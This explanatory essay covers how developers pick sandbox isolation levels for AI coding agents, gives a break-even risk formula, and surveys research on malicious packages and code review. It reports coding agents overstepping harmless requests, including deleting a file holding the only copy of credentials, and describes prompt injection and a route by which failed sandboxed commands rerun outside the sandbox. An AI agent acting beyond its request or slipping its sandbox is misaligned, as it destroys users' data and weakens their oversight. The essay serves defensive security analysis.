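# Who decides how risky an AI agent's task is before its isolation level is chosen

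## Isolation levels and the decision that comes before them

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, usually a shell (a text interface for running commands), a file editor and a way to fetch web pages. The user describes a job in ordinary words. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next one, sometimes dozens of times before the job ends. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all work this way.

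Unless something prevents it, those commands run under the user's own account and can access everything that account can. The agent may run code that somebody wrote to do harm, or read a file or web page containing a prompt injection, which is text planted there to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The usual remedy is a sandbox, meaning any enforced boundary around what a running program can read, change or contact. Sandboxes differ in how strong and how inconvenient they are, so before the first command runs, a person or a program has to choose how tightly to confine the agent. This is called the isolation level, and choosing it depends on judging how risky the task is.

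In a routine task, a developer asks an agent to clone an unfamiliar repository (a project's code together with its history), install its packages and run its tests. Cloning only copies files. Installing brings in more code, often from people the developer has never heard of. Some packages run their own scripts during installation, so the machine may already be running strangers' code that quite possibly nobody has read. The tests then execute the repository's code.

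### One task at six levels

Without a sandbox, an agent's commands can reach the same files, networks and credentials as the user's account, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, lists credentials that may be on a developer's machine, including API keys, cloud credentials, access tokens in project files and SSH keys for other computers. A hostile install script could copy all of them, or edit a file that the shell runs at every start so that the script's code runs again in later sessions. The advantages of having no sandbox are full speed, no set-up and tools that all work.

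The lightest real boundary is an operating-system process sandbox. It uses Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux to block certain file and network requests from a command and every process the command starts. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and in the ordinary modes it needs approval for each new internet host. The install script can no longer edit the shell's start-up file, but it can still read most of the disk, including credential files, because the sandbox allows reading by default.

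Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the set-up effort as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the loss of speed as minimal too, with some file operations slightly slower. The bigger drawback is that some tools stop working, which in this task mostly affects the tests. Jest, a widely used JavaScript test runner, can hang unless the user switches off its file-watching helper, and Docker commands fail. Most database drivers cannot connect even to an approved host, because they don't use the proxy, the program through which all permitted traffic has to pass. A test suite that needs an outside database will therefore probably fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

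This boundary covers shell commands only. The agent's built-in file tools run outside it, as do hooks (commands the agent software starts automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that supply extra tools). Anthropic offers a separate wrapper, still a beta preview, that puts the whole agent inside the same kind of sandbox.

A container gives the task its own file system, which holds only what the user copies or mounts there. Packages install inside the container, and the home directory is absent unless somebody mounts it. But containers and process sandboxes both share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections. NVIDIA warns that hostile code can exploit a flaw in that kernel to reach the whole machine. Anthropic rates the set-up effort as medium for a ready-made development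 container and medium to high for a custom one. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper that proposes a lighter alternative, argues that a container's overhead can be out of proportion to a Python command that lasts 50 milliseconds. The overhead matters less for a package installation that takes minutes.

The vendors differ somewhat on how far to rely on a container. Anthropic publishes an example container whose firewall blocks connections to unapproved destinations, and considers this setup suitable for unattended work. OpenAI is more cautious, warning in *Agent approvals & security* that if Codex runs inside a development container with its own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI advises using this setup only for trusted repositories.

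gVisor, an open-source project, deals with the shared kernel by putting a substitute in front of it. Its developers describe gVisor as an application kernel, as opposed to a virtual machine or a filter. When a program inside makes a system call (a request to the kernel), gVisor intercepts the call and handles it in ordinary user-level software. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, this protects against most known Linux vulnerabilities and against container escapes. The price is weaker compatibility and more time per system call, as gVisor's developers acknowledge, and *Sandlock* singles out build tools as a source of trouble. Installing packages means writing a great many small files, so that step would probably feel the slowdown most. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation.

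A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so exploiting a flaw in that kernel does not by itself give an attacker control of the host. Anthropic rates virtual machines as high-effort to set up, though Docker now offers a free packaged version, Docker Sandboxes. NVIDIA finds that the overhead of virtualisation is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Start-up delay can still be a problem when an agent sends each script to a fresh remote sandbox, and *Readie* (2026) traces much of that delay to loading packages and data.

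Function suffers more than speed here. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five microVM tools for coding agents. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The paper is by SideKernel's developers, who warn against generalising from the results, but even in their own tests the two best tools failed four. A smaller problem is that Docker Sandboxes make only the project's agent settings available inside, not those in the user's home directory.

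A microVM's private kernel does not protect the folder that the agent is working on. By default, according to Docker's *Workspace trust*, the agent's changes appear on the host immediately. They can include changes to build files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when the developer commits or pushes. Changes to hooks do not appear in Git's ordinary list of changes. Code that could do no damage inside the microVM may then run on the host at the next commit. Claude Code's process sandbox is much lighter than a microVM but forbids writes to those hooks, so a stronger isolation level does not always protect everything that a weaker one does.

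The most isolated option is a separate machine that holds none of the user's credentials. Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor all rent out something close to this. OpenAI's Codex cloud suits the example task well because it installs the packages in a set-up phase with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user decides otherwise. Before the agent starts, OpenAI also deletes any secrets the user has configured. But a hostile package would run its install script during set-up, while those secrets are still present, so the arrangement is safest when the user hasn't configured any.

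A rented machine needs almost no set-up beyond an account. In June 2026 GitHub charged $0.000024 per second of running time plus $0.000003 per second for each gibibyte of memory, so an hour with four gibibytes cost about 13 cents. The user loses some convenience. For example, uncommitted changes and extension tools do not automatically transfer to the cloud sessions offered in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The machine can still damage any outside service it has access to, and the code it sends back still needs review before it runs on the user's own computer.

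### Files, network and credentials

The name of an isolation level doesn't specify which files, network connections and credentials an agent can use. In Claude Code, a user can turn off file isolation and keep network isolation, while credentials have their own settings, with no built-in list of files to protect. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* also treats files, network and credentials separately in the Copilot app, where a newly enabled sandbox leaves the internet open and the user's Git login available. With these defaults, a cloned repository can still send data out after a developer turns the sandbox on.

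An open network is the most serious of these oversights because no isolation level makes up for it. Anthropic warns that any approach that allows outbound traffic can leak whatever the agent can read. A microVM that contains an API key and has an open connection will leak that key as easily as a bare laptop would, despite the extra kernel. The connection can't be cut for the whole task because cloning and installing both need it, so most tools offer a list of permitted hosts. Such a list reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic cautions that a broad entry such as github.com can itself provide a way out, and many developers clone from that host.

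File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic explains that a subverted agent could send out SSH keys if it had no network limits, and could alter the system to regain network access if it had no file limits. Credentials are often the easiest part to get right. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with a simple or empty set of credentials and adding only what the task needs. Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool can also give a command a placeholder while a proxy outside the sandbox supplies the real credential to approved hosts. A public repository with public packages normally needs no credentials, and its tests can often run with the network off, so the tightest workable settings change from one step of the task to the next. None of these settings affects what the agent sends to the company that runs the model.

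### Trust, isolation and approval

Three judgements are easy to confuse. Deciding whether to trust a folder is a judgement about its contents, and the tool typically prompts for it once, when the folder opens. Choosing an isolation level means deciding what a command could touch if it turned out to be hostile. Approving an action concerns one command at one moment.

VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes trust, approval and sandboxing more clearly than most documentation does. An untrusted folder opens in a restricted mode that disables agents and stops the project's own tasks and settings from running code. Trusting the folder lifts those limits, and MCP servers that the repository configures can then start without another prompt. Approval determines whether an action may run without confirmation, and sandboxing determines which resources the process can reach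 once it runs. A developer who trusts a cloned folder just to get the agent working has therefore not chosen an isolation level, and approving an install command does not guarantee what the packages will do.

Part of the confusion comes from the products, which link the judgements. Codex may start in a read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, so a decision about trust changes the isolation level. Claude Code has a mode in which sandboxed commands run without a permission prompt, so the isolation level determines whether the user is asked for approval. Approval can also change the isolation level. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. An allow rule (a standing instruction that lets a class of actions run unprompted) that matches the command also approves the retry. Someone who wrote such a rule to stop being asked about the test command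 may therefore have the tests running outside the sandbox without a prompt.

### Who decides, and what the tools do unasked

The user can choose a level by hand for each task. An administrator can also impose one, as OpenAI does for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes the company's configuration, which permits only the read-only mode and the mode that confines writing to the workspace, and requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains. Either the user or the administrator can also write rules that select a level in advance. The vendor decides, through its defaults, for users who never open the settings.

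Models are newer to this role, and vendors mostly limit them to approving actions. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check, instead of the user, would review actions by default on most paid plans. When a command cannot run in the sandbox, Cursor's recommended mode sends it to a classifier, a model that labels it acceptable or dangerous. Neither product has a model pick the isolation level for a whole task, but in Claude Code's auto mode, models can already adjust the isolation for a single command. The agent can list the hosts that the command needs, and if the classifier agrees, the network opens to those hosts for that command only.

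Settings in a repository can also affect isolation, which is a problem when the repository itself is the suspected risk. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a project's sandbox file takes priority over the user's, within limits set by team administrators and Cursor's built-in rules. Claude Code accepts some repository settings that loosen the sandbox, unless an administrator or the user has locked it, but it never lets a repository turn off file isolation.

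Defaults for work on the user's own machine differ widely. The table reflects vendors' documentation from the second half of 2026, except for the Codex entry, which dates from June.

| Tool | Local sandbox before the user changes anything | Outbound network once the sandbox is on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Off | Closed; each new host needs approval in the ordinary modes |
| Codex | On | Closed |
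| Cursor | On for shell commands where possible, in the recommended mode | Open to a built-in list of package registries and code hosts |
| Copilot app | Off, unless an administrator requires it | Open |
| Copilot command-line tool | Off, unless an administrator requires it | Open |
| VS Code agents | Off | Open |
| Zed | On, from release 1.14 | Restricted |
| Kilo Code | Off | Restricted, unless the user lifts the restriction |

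The VS Code entry comes from its August *AI settings reference*, and later pages do not give the sandbox's default setting. Among smaller products, the code editor Zed turned its sandbox on for all users, while the coding agent Kilo Code leaves the choice to them. Even when a sandbox is on, it may hide few files from the agent. Cursor by default lets the agent read files outside the project, and Zed lets terminal commands read most of the disk.

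Tools also differ in what they do when the sandbox cannot start, for example because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap. By default, Claude Code runs the commands without a sandbox, though a user or administrator can set it to exit at start-up instead. Kilo Code and the Copilot app refuse to run the command. A developer who asked Claude Code for a sandbox but did not check that it started may therefore be installing the unfamiliar packages with no isolation.

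## What has to be estimated before choosing a level

Whether that developer needed a sandbox, or something stronger, depends on how likely harm is and how much the stronger level would save. The choice involves four quantities:

- p is the chance that the task goes badly, because the code is hostile, the agent obeys a prompt injection or the agent makes a damaging mistake of its own.
- L is the loss if that happens and nothing limits it. It depends mostly on the credentials and data in reach.
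- r is the share of that loss that an isolation level fails to prevent. At r = 1 the level is useless against the harm in question, and at r = 0 it is perfect.
- C is the level's cost per task, including computing charges, waiting and the developer's own time.

### The break-even probability

At any given level, a task costs C + p × r × L on average. The developer pays C every time, and the rest is the expected loss that gets through. The stronger level is therefore the cheaper choice when

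`C_strong + p × r_strong × L < C_weak + p × r_weak × L`

Solving for p gives the break-even probability, above which the stronger level is worth its cost:

`p* = (C_strong − C_weak) / (L × (r_weak − r_strong))`

The numerator is the extra cost of the stronger level, and the denominator is the loss it would prevent if the task went badly. People use the same reasoning to decide whether a forecast of rain justifies moving a picnic. *The threshold model revisited* credits Pauker and Kassirer with a medical version, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good.

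The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the weaker level is a process sandbox that lets a hostile script read the developer's keys and send them out, so r = 0.90. The stronger level is a microVM with no keys inside and a short list of permitted hosts, so r = 0.05. The microVM costs an extra $2 per task, and L is $40,000. If the task goes badly, the microVM prevents (0.90 − 0.05) × $40,000 = $34,000 of loss. The break-even probability is 2 / 34,000, or 1 in 17,000.

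Nobody can tell by looking at a repository whether its risk is above or below a threshold like that. A developer who calls a repository almost certainly fine might mean a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, which call for opposite choices. Developers can't realistically settle the question from personal experience either. After n tasks without an incident, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 17,000 takes about 51,000 clean tasks. At ten unfamiliar repositories per working day, that is about twenty years, assuming the developer would notice every theft.

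L and C are easier to judge than r. A developer can list the keys on a machine, check what each one opens and time the setup of a sandbox. Both also have a large effect on the answer, as the table shows by keeping r fixed.

| Extra cost per task | L | Break-even probability |
| :- | :- | :- |
| $2 | $40,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| $2 | $500 | about 1 in 213 |
| $50 | $500 | about 1 in 9 |
| $50 | $40,000 | 1 in 680 |

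Removing the credentials leaves only $500 worth of work at stake and raises the threshold eighty-fold. If the microVM also costs $50 more per task, it is worth the money only when the chance of trouble exceeds about 1 in 9, and a developer who believed the chance was that high would probably not run the code at all. The real threshold may be even higher. Without the credentials, most of what could be lost is in the project folder, which the agent must be able to change at either level, so the microVM's advantage in r would shrink.

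### What is known about the chance of hostile code

Package registries give a rough idea of how common malicious packages are. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a malware detector on 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main public registry for Python, over 37 days. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, or about 1 in 1,000 of those scanned. The chance per installation is probably much lower, because developers mostly install popular, established packages.

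The rate of malware reports on PyPI depends heavily on the denominator. In its review of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports, 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files, or roughly one report for every 65 new projects or every 1,950 new files. Neither ratio gives the chance that a particular installation does harm, because that would require a count of victims, which *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) describes as impossible to give.

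A single task also brings in many packages. On npm, the main JavaScript registry, an average package implicitly trusts 79 others, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). The task's risk is then roughly the sum of 80 small risks. To keep the total below 1 in 17,000, the average risk per package would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. Vanderlee and Carrera report in *Batten Down Your Packages* (2026) that only 2.2% of npm packages declare scripts that run at installation, and that npm has disabled these by default since July 2026. This reduces the risk from installation scripts, but running the tests still executes code from the packages.

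A package's risk can also change within hours. Vanderlee and Carrera, who work on threat intelligence at Google, describe how attackers took over an axios maintainer's account in March 2026 and published versions with a hostile dependency. Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and the hostile versions were available for less than three hours. Three hours is about 1/2,900 of a year, so someone who installed the newest version at a random moment that year would have had up to a 1 in 2,900 chance of getting a hostile one, almost six times the threshold in the example. This calculation uses hindsight about a package that attackers did choose, and the chance would be zero for most packages. But the developer would have had to know in advance whether attackers would choose axios.

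### Judging the other three

The second wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025, gives an idea of what can be accessed on developers' machines and build servers. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 33,185 distinct secrets in the files the worm had made public. At least 3,760 of them still worked when the company checked, and GitHub credentials were the most common.

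The cost of such a theft depends on what the keys open and how often a thief would use them to get in. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average data breach at $4.99 million. Setting L at $40,000 therefore assumes that about one theft in 125 leads to an average breach. This estimate is probably too low for someone whose laptop holds the key to a company's customer database, and it is far too high for a hobbyist with no paid accounts.

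The developer can also reduce L instead of estimating it. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing. The developer should not count this benefit twice. Deleting a key from the machine lowers L at every isolation level, but if only the microVM keeps the key out of reach, that lowers r for the microVM.

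There is little evidence on r. NVIDIA lists what can still go wrong after its mandatory controls are in place, including kernel flaws and secrets that the agent can read, but gives no probabilities. The list also includes the build-up of secrets and exploitable code in a sandbox that stays in use, so r can rise from task to task even if no one changes a setting. NVIDIA recommends rebuilding the sandbox regularly, for instance every week for a virtual machine.

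Loose settings raise r as well. Suppose the developer in the example pays the extra $2 for a microVM but copies the keys into it and leaves the network open. If r falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, the microVM prevents $2,000 of loss instead of $34,000, and the threshold rises from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 1,000. If r doesn't fall at all, the microVM isn't worth the extra $2 at any probability.

The machine's share of C is usually small. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a prototype that copies the workspace so that it can undo failed commands. A package installation took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, that difference is worth about five cents. At the same rate, the $2 in the example pays for 72 seconds of attention, and $50 pays for half an hour, which somebody could easily spend finding out why a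 test suite fails inside a microVM. Set-up time should be spread over all the tasks that benefit from it. Three hours of configuration costs $300, or $2 a task over 150 tasks.

Sandboxing may still feel much more burdensome to developers. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox. Perhaps they find sandboxes too inconvenient or have never considered p and L.

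### Why hostile code and agent error need separate estimates

When Clinton reviews a proposed use of an agent, he first asks what untrusted content the agent will take in. If there is none, he considers the risk specific to agents to be near zero. That seems too optimistic, because agents also do damage on harmless tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 130 of them, the model had taken a wrong action, such as deleting files it was supposed to archive, while prompt injection played a part in 21. These counts don't give the relative frequency of the two problems, since victims may never notice a quiet theft and so never report it.

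The chance of agent error depends on different factors than the chance of hostile code. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs and recorded whether they did anything outside the request. In one scenario, the agent had to tidy a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted that file.

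The researchers also ran pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included a description of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the description and 17.1% without it. The rate also varied by product. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%.

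None of these percentages can serve as p for everyday work. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios that could separate a cautious agent from a reckless one, and counted some actions that did no damage, such as reading a sensitive file. A second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), adapts its scenarios to draw out this behaviour, which occurred in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The more useful result is that a clearer prompt or a different product can greatly reduce the risk of error, though neither changes how hostile a repository is.

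A new model can also change the risk. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helped with security incidents. After its model was upgraded from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, with the same tools and permissions, it asked another agent to write a fix, which it had never done before. A human reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm resulted, but an estimate based on the old model would have missed this behaviour.

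The losses also differ, and many mistakes can be reversed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Zhong and colleagues found that the damage was permanent in 40% of the reports where they could tell, but people seldom report actions that went well. A backup makes many deletions easy to undo, but it doesn't help with a stolen key, which the owner has to revoke before somebody uses it.

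A given level also has a different r for each, since a microVM keeps a hostile package away from the home directory but leaves the project folder exposed to the agent's mistakes. Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% involved harm outside the project, where a tighter boundary could have helped. In most of the rest, the harm would have occurred inside the boundary.

The solution is to calculate `p × L × (r_weak − r_strong)` separately for each kind of harm, add the results and compare the total with the extra cost. As another illustration, suppose the chance of hostile code is 1 in 50,000, with L and r as in the first example. The stronger level then saves an average of 68 cents per task. Suppose also that a serious agent error has a chance of 1 in 500 and costs $2,000 in lost work, but the stronger level cuts r only from 0.90 to 0.80. This saves another 40 cents, for a total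 of $1.08, which does not justify spending $2. If the developer had instead combined the two probabilities and applied the $40,000 loss to both, the saving would have been about $69, and the microVM would have seemed well worth the $2. Prompt injection also needs a separate calculation, because its probability depends on both what the agent reads and how well the model resists, while its losses resemble those of hostile code.

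### What the formula leaves out

L is an average, which a few enormous losses can dominate. Claims Journal (2020) reported an analysis by the research firm Cyentia in which the mean loss from a data breach was $19 million, while a typical loss was about $200,000. Cyentia's later report, *IRIS 2025* (2025), puts the median loss from a significant security incident at almost $3 million, up from $190,000. A developer who uses a typical loss for L will leave out most of the expected damage, but the mean is hard to estimate because it depends on rare disasters.

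Even a correct estimate of the mean loss would not be enough for some companies. In the formula, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 million counts the same as a certain loss of $5,000. A small company that could survive losing $5,000 but not $5 million has good reason to pay for more isolation than the formula gives, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it returns on average.

The formula also counts only the losses that somebody has included in L, and many losses fall on other people. Shai-Hulud used one victim's GitHub credentials to publish another victim's secrets. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a case, not involving a coding agent, in which North Korean attackers compromised a developer's machine at one organisation and used it to steal about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from another. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* found that supply-chain compromises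 (attacks through software that the victims trust) affected the most secondary victims.

If the developer in the first example stands to lose $40,000 and others stand to lose $360,000, the threshold is 1 in 17,000 for the developer alone and 1 in 170,000 for everyone together. If the risk falls between the two, a developer who counts only their own losses will choose the weaker level, correctly by that measure, even though the people who bear the rest of the loss would have chosen the stronger one.

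## How developers judge code they did not write

Developers can't measure the chance that a repository is hostile, so they judge its safety by easily visible trust signals, such as GitHub stars, download counts, a well-known author or a badge. Researchers have studied this mainly in developers who choose packages or review small changes.

### Choosing a package

Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022), in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, asked npm users how important 17 factors were when choosing a package, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). They invited developers who used an unusually large number of packages, and 118 of the 895 they reached replied. Documentation had the highest average rating (4.64), followed by downloads (4.30), stars (3.97) and vulnerabilities (3.70), while badges averaged only 2.25. The vulnerabilities factor covered flaws in a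 package's dependencies, not whether its author meant harm.

Reading the source code was not one of the 17 factors, so the ranking doesn't measure how many people do it. Respondents could add their own factors, but the researchers found no new ones in the 30 answers they received. One developer did mention checking the tests by hand in the code.

The researchers also compared 2,527 packages. Those that many other packages depend on tend to have more downloads, more stars and longer introductory documents. This fits the survey, but it doesn't show that stars lead people to adopt a package, since a package that is already popular will collect stars.

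Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested experimentally whether stars and downloads lead to more downloads. In 2023 they took 622 new Python packages with public repositories, asked acquaintances to star 100 of them, and bought 50 more stars each for 25 of those. Compared with the untouched packages, the median package gained 19 stars from acquaintances alone and 69 with the purchased stars. Neither group had detectably more downloads over the following months. In a second experiment, they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times. Later downloads of those packages didn't rise relative to 19,102 others.

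Developers may therefore rely on stars less than they report. But the treatments were small, as Shen and Sood point out, and thousands of stars might have had an effect where 69 did not. New packages also get few visitors, so perhaps hardly anyone saw the extra stars. Neither experiment could have detected a single company installing one hostile package, which would be a serious incident.

### How much of the code they read

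For *Trusting code in the wild*, Imtiaz, Shabrina and Williams (2023) used two years of records from 1,644 packages in the programming language Rust to work out which developers had collaborated. They sent a survey to 1,995 developers who had worked with at least five others, and 206 replied. Only 24.4% said they always or often review changes in outside packages before adding or updating them, and 27.7% said they always or often look at who wrote or reviewed those changes. Yet 50.5% said that the reputations of these people always or often affect how carefully they review.

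The last two figures seem inconsistent, because an author's reputation can't influence someone who never checks the author's name. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of the few occasions when they do review, or of the reputation of the package as a whole.

Respondents also said they are most likely to review a package when they first adopt it, and may read only the release notes for later updates. This leaves them exposed to malicious updates like those to axios.

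A follow-up with the same main title, by Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), reports 285 replies. They apparently came from the same 1,995 invitations, so the follow-up is a larger version of the first survey and doesn't independently confirm it. The main shares were nearly the same, at 24%, 29% and 51%. The follow-up is more useful for understanding why people don't read the code. In the written answers, 44 respondents said they skim for anything noteworthy, 32 trusted the ecosystem's projects, community and tools to keep them safe, and 29 said that reviewing every change is too hard. Five considered bad code too rare to justify the effort. Some respondents suspected that trust in the ecosystem was misplaced.

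Hamer and colleagues also showed each respondent the names of ten Rust developers and asked how closely they would review code from each. Of the 241 people who answered for all ten, 148 gave the same answer for every developer. The researchers estimated each developer's reputation from their position in the network of collaborators. One measure, based on how few links separate a developer from everyone else, was related to how closely respondents would review that developer's code, but all the measures together explained at most 13% of the variation in the answers. In 87 of the 736 cases where the respondent or the named developer had reviewed the other's code, the respondent had never heard of the developer.

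These surveys probably overstate how much developers read. Respondents described their own habits, most of the people invited didn't reply, and active contributors to widely used packages are likely more careful than the average developer. Some respondents also misread the question about the ten names. Of the 97 people in the first survey who explained why they had given the same answer throughout, 30 seemed to be describing how they review contributions to their own projects, which they check line by line.

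People also skip reading code when it arrives a few lines at a time, so volume can't be the only reason they don't read it. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about code editors that propose the next edit and apply it at the press of a key. Of the developers, 81.1% had noticed security problems in these suggestions, but only 12.3% explicitly checked suggested code for security, and 32.0% admitted to skimming or rarely scrutinising it.

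### How labels affect a reviewer

Even developers who do read the code can be influenced by what they are told about it. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 students as they reviewed six patches (proposed fixes) for jFreeChart, an open-source program for drawing charts. Each patch was labelled with a priority (high or low) and an author (a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a developer paid $40). The researchers varied these labels but not the code, to separate the effect of a label from the quality of a patch.

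Participants spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority patches and 406 seconds on low-priority ones, and rated the high-priority patches better overall. They accepted 56% of the high-priority patches and 50% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The author's seniority had less effect. Participants paid more attention to the relevant parts of the code when the author was senior, but they accepted patches from junior authors (57%) about as often as those from senior ones (54%).

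Afterwards, 68% of participants said that urgency hadn't affected their decisions to accept or reject code, and about 60% said the same of the author's experience. Yabesi and colleagues conclude that participants overlooked a substantial influence on their decisions. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The labels had no measurable effect on what participants accepted, so those who denied being influenced may have been right. The labels did affect how participants read the code and, in the case of priority, how good they thought it was, but few showed any sign of knowing this. Only 2.6% mentioned the author's experience when they listed what had mattered most in their reviews.

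The urgency label made people slower and more thorough, but it described the importance of the bug, and everyone had ten minutes per patch whatever the label. The experiment therefore doesn't show how developers read when they are in a hurry. The participants were students, and none of the patches was malicious. Several of the results only just reach statistical significance, and with so many comparisons some could be flukes. The paper's description of its method also includes a passage that seems to belong to a different experiment, on AI assistance, which is a reason not to rely on the finer details.

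### What reviewers catch

Reading code helps only if the reader recognises the problem. The most relevant controlled experiments used code with security flaws that programmers commonly introduce by accident.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines. At least 105 of them had three or more years of professional experience. For 80 participants, the change contained an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. The other 66 received code that didn't check whether a number was negative. The researchers didn't mention security until the first review was over, when they told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and gave those who had missed it a second chance. Sixty people still didn't find it.

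A year later, in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers' frame of mind explained why they missed flaws. Their 150 participants reviewed code with two flaws: an error message that exposed sensitive data and the use of MD5, an outdated method for protecting passwords. Of the 33 who received no special instructions, only one found the error message flaw. Telling the others to look for security problems raised the odds of finding a flaw about eightfold. Some of them also got a checklist, but it didn't help, even when every item was relevant to the code.

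| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found once told to look for security problems |
| :- | :- | :- |
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Missing check for a negative number | 21% | 32% |
| MD5 used for passwords | 21% | 62% |
| Sensitive data in an error message | 3% | 46% |

In the top two rows, the right-hand column includes people who had found the flaw before the warning, while the bottom two rows compare separate groups. All these figures are catch rates, the share of dangerous cases that a judge stops. The experiments can't measure the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a judge wrongly stops, because every version of the code contained a flaw.

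If p is the chance that code is hostile and c is the reviewer's catch rate, then code that passes the review is still hostile with a probability of about `p × (1 − c)`. If p is 1 in 1,000, roughly the rate that Montaruli and colleagues found on PyPI, even the highest catch rate in the table, 81%, would reduce the risk only to about 1 in 5,300. To get below the threshold of 1 in 17,000 in the earlier microVM example, the reviewer would need to read all of the code and catch 94% of the hostile code.

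Developers might spot malicious code more easily than an accidental flaw, since an install script that copies SSH keys has few innocent explanations. They might also find it harder to spot, because an attacker has a reason to hide it. No controlled experiment appears to have measured how often developers recognise a malicious package when they read its code.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) came closer by using insecure code that an attacker might plant. The researchers gave 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, three programming tasks. One group worked without an AI tool, another used a tool that completes code as the developer types, and a third used a tool that writes code on request. The researchers had poisoned the tools to suggest insecure code. Developers with the code-writing tool accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90%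 of instances.

These percentages are rough because the groups were small. The planted code was also insecure rather than openly destructive, and the developers were trying to finish a task and had not been told to audit anything. But a developer who clones a repository to get it working is in much the same position.

Developers also can't rely on a feeling that the code is fine. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security-related tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Although they knew the researchers would assess security, none produced a fully secure solution, and many didn't realise their solutions were insecure.

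### Why reputation is better evidence of quality than of good intentions

Developers understandably rely on reputation, because they can check a package's author and download count in seconds but cannot read all the code they use. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) notes that a project's indirect dependencies, the packages that its packages need, can quickly run into the hundreds or thousands, which leaves developers with "blind approvals". Even one medium-sized project, such as jFreeChart with its roughly 300,000 lines of code, is too much to read. The students in the eye-tracking experiment took about seven minutes over patches of at most 76 lines. Even at 76 lines every seven minutes, reading all of jFreeChart would take about 460 hours, or more than eleven working weeks.

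The shortcut is a sensible guide to quality. A programmer who has written careful code for years will probably continue to do so, and a package with many users has many people to report its bugs, which nobody has tried to hide. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks on open-source software, distinguishes vulnerable packages, which contain flaws that somebody introduced by accident, from malicious packages, which contain flaws that somebody put there to exploit.

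An attacker can choose which signals to display. Shen and Sood discuss this using signalling theory, which holds that a signal is informative only to the extent that it is hard to fake. A long record of good work is hard to fake, but attackers can buy stars, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account also takes over the maintainer's record. Popularity can even be a reason for caution, because a malicious version of a popular package will reach more victims.

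Trust signals separate many malicious packages from legitimate ones. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that 91.4% of legitimate packages link to a homepage and a code repository, while malicious packages mostly don't. Malicious packages also tend to have shorter descriptions, and nearly 60% of them depend on no other packages.

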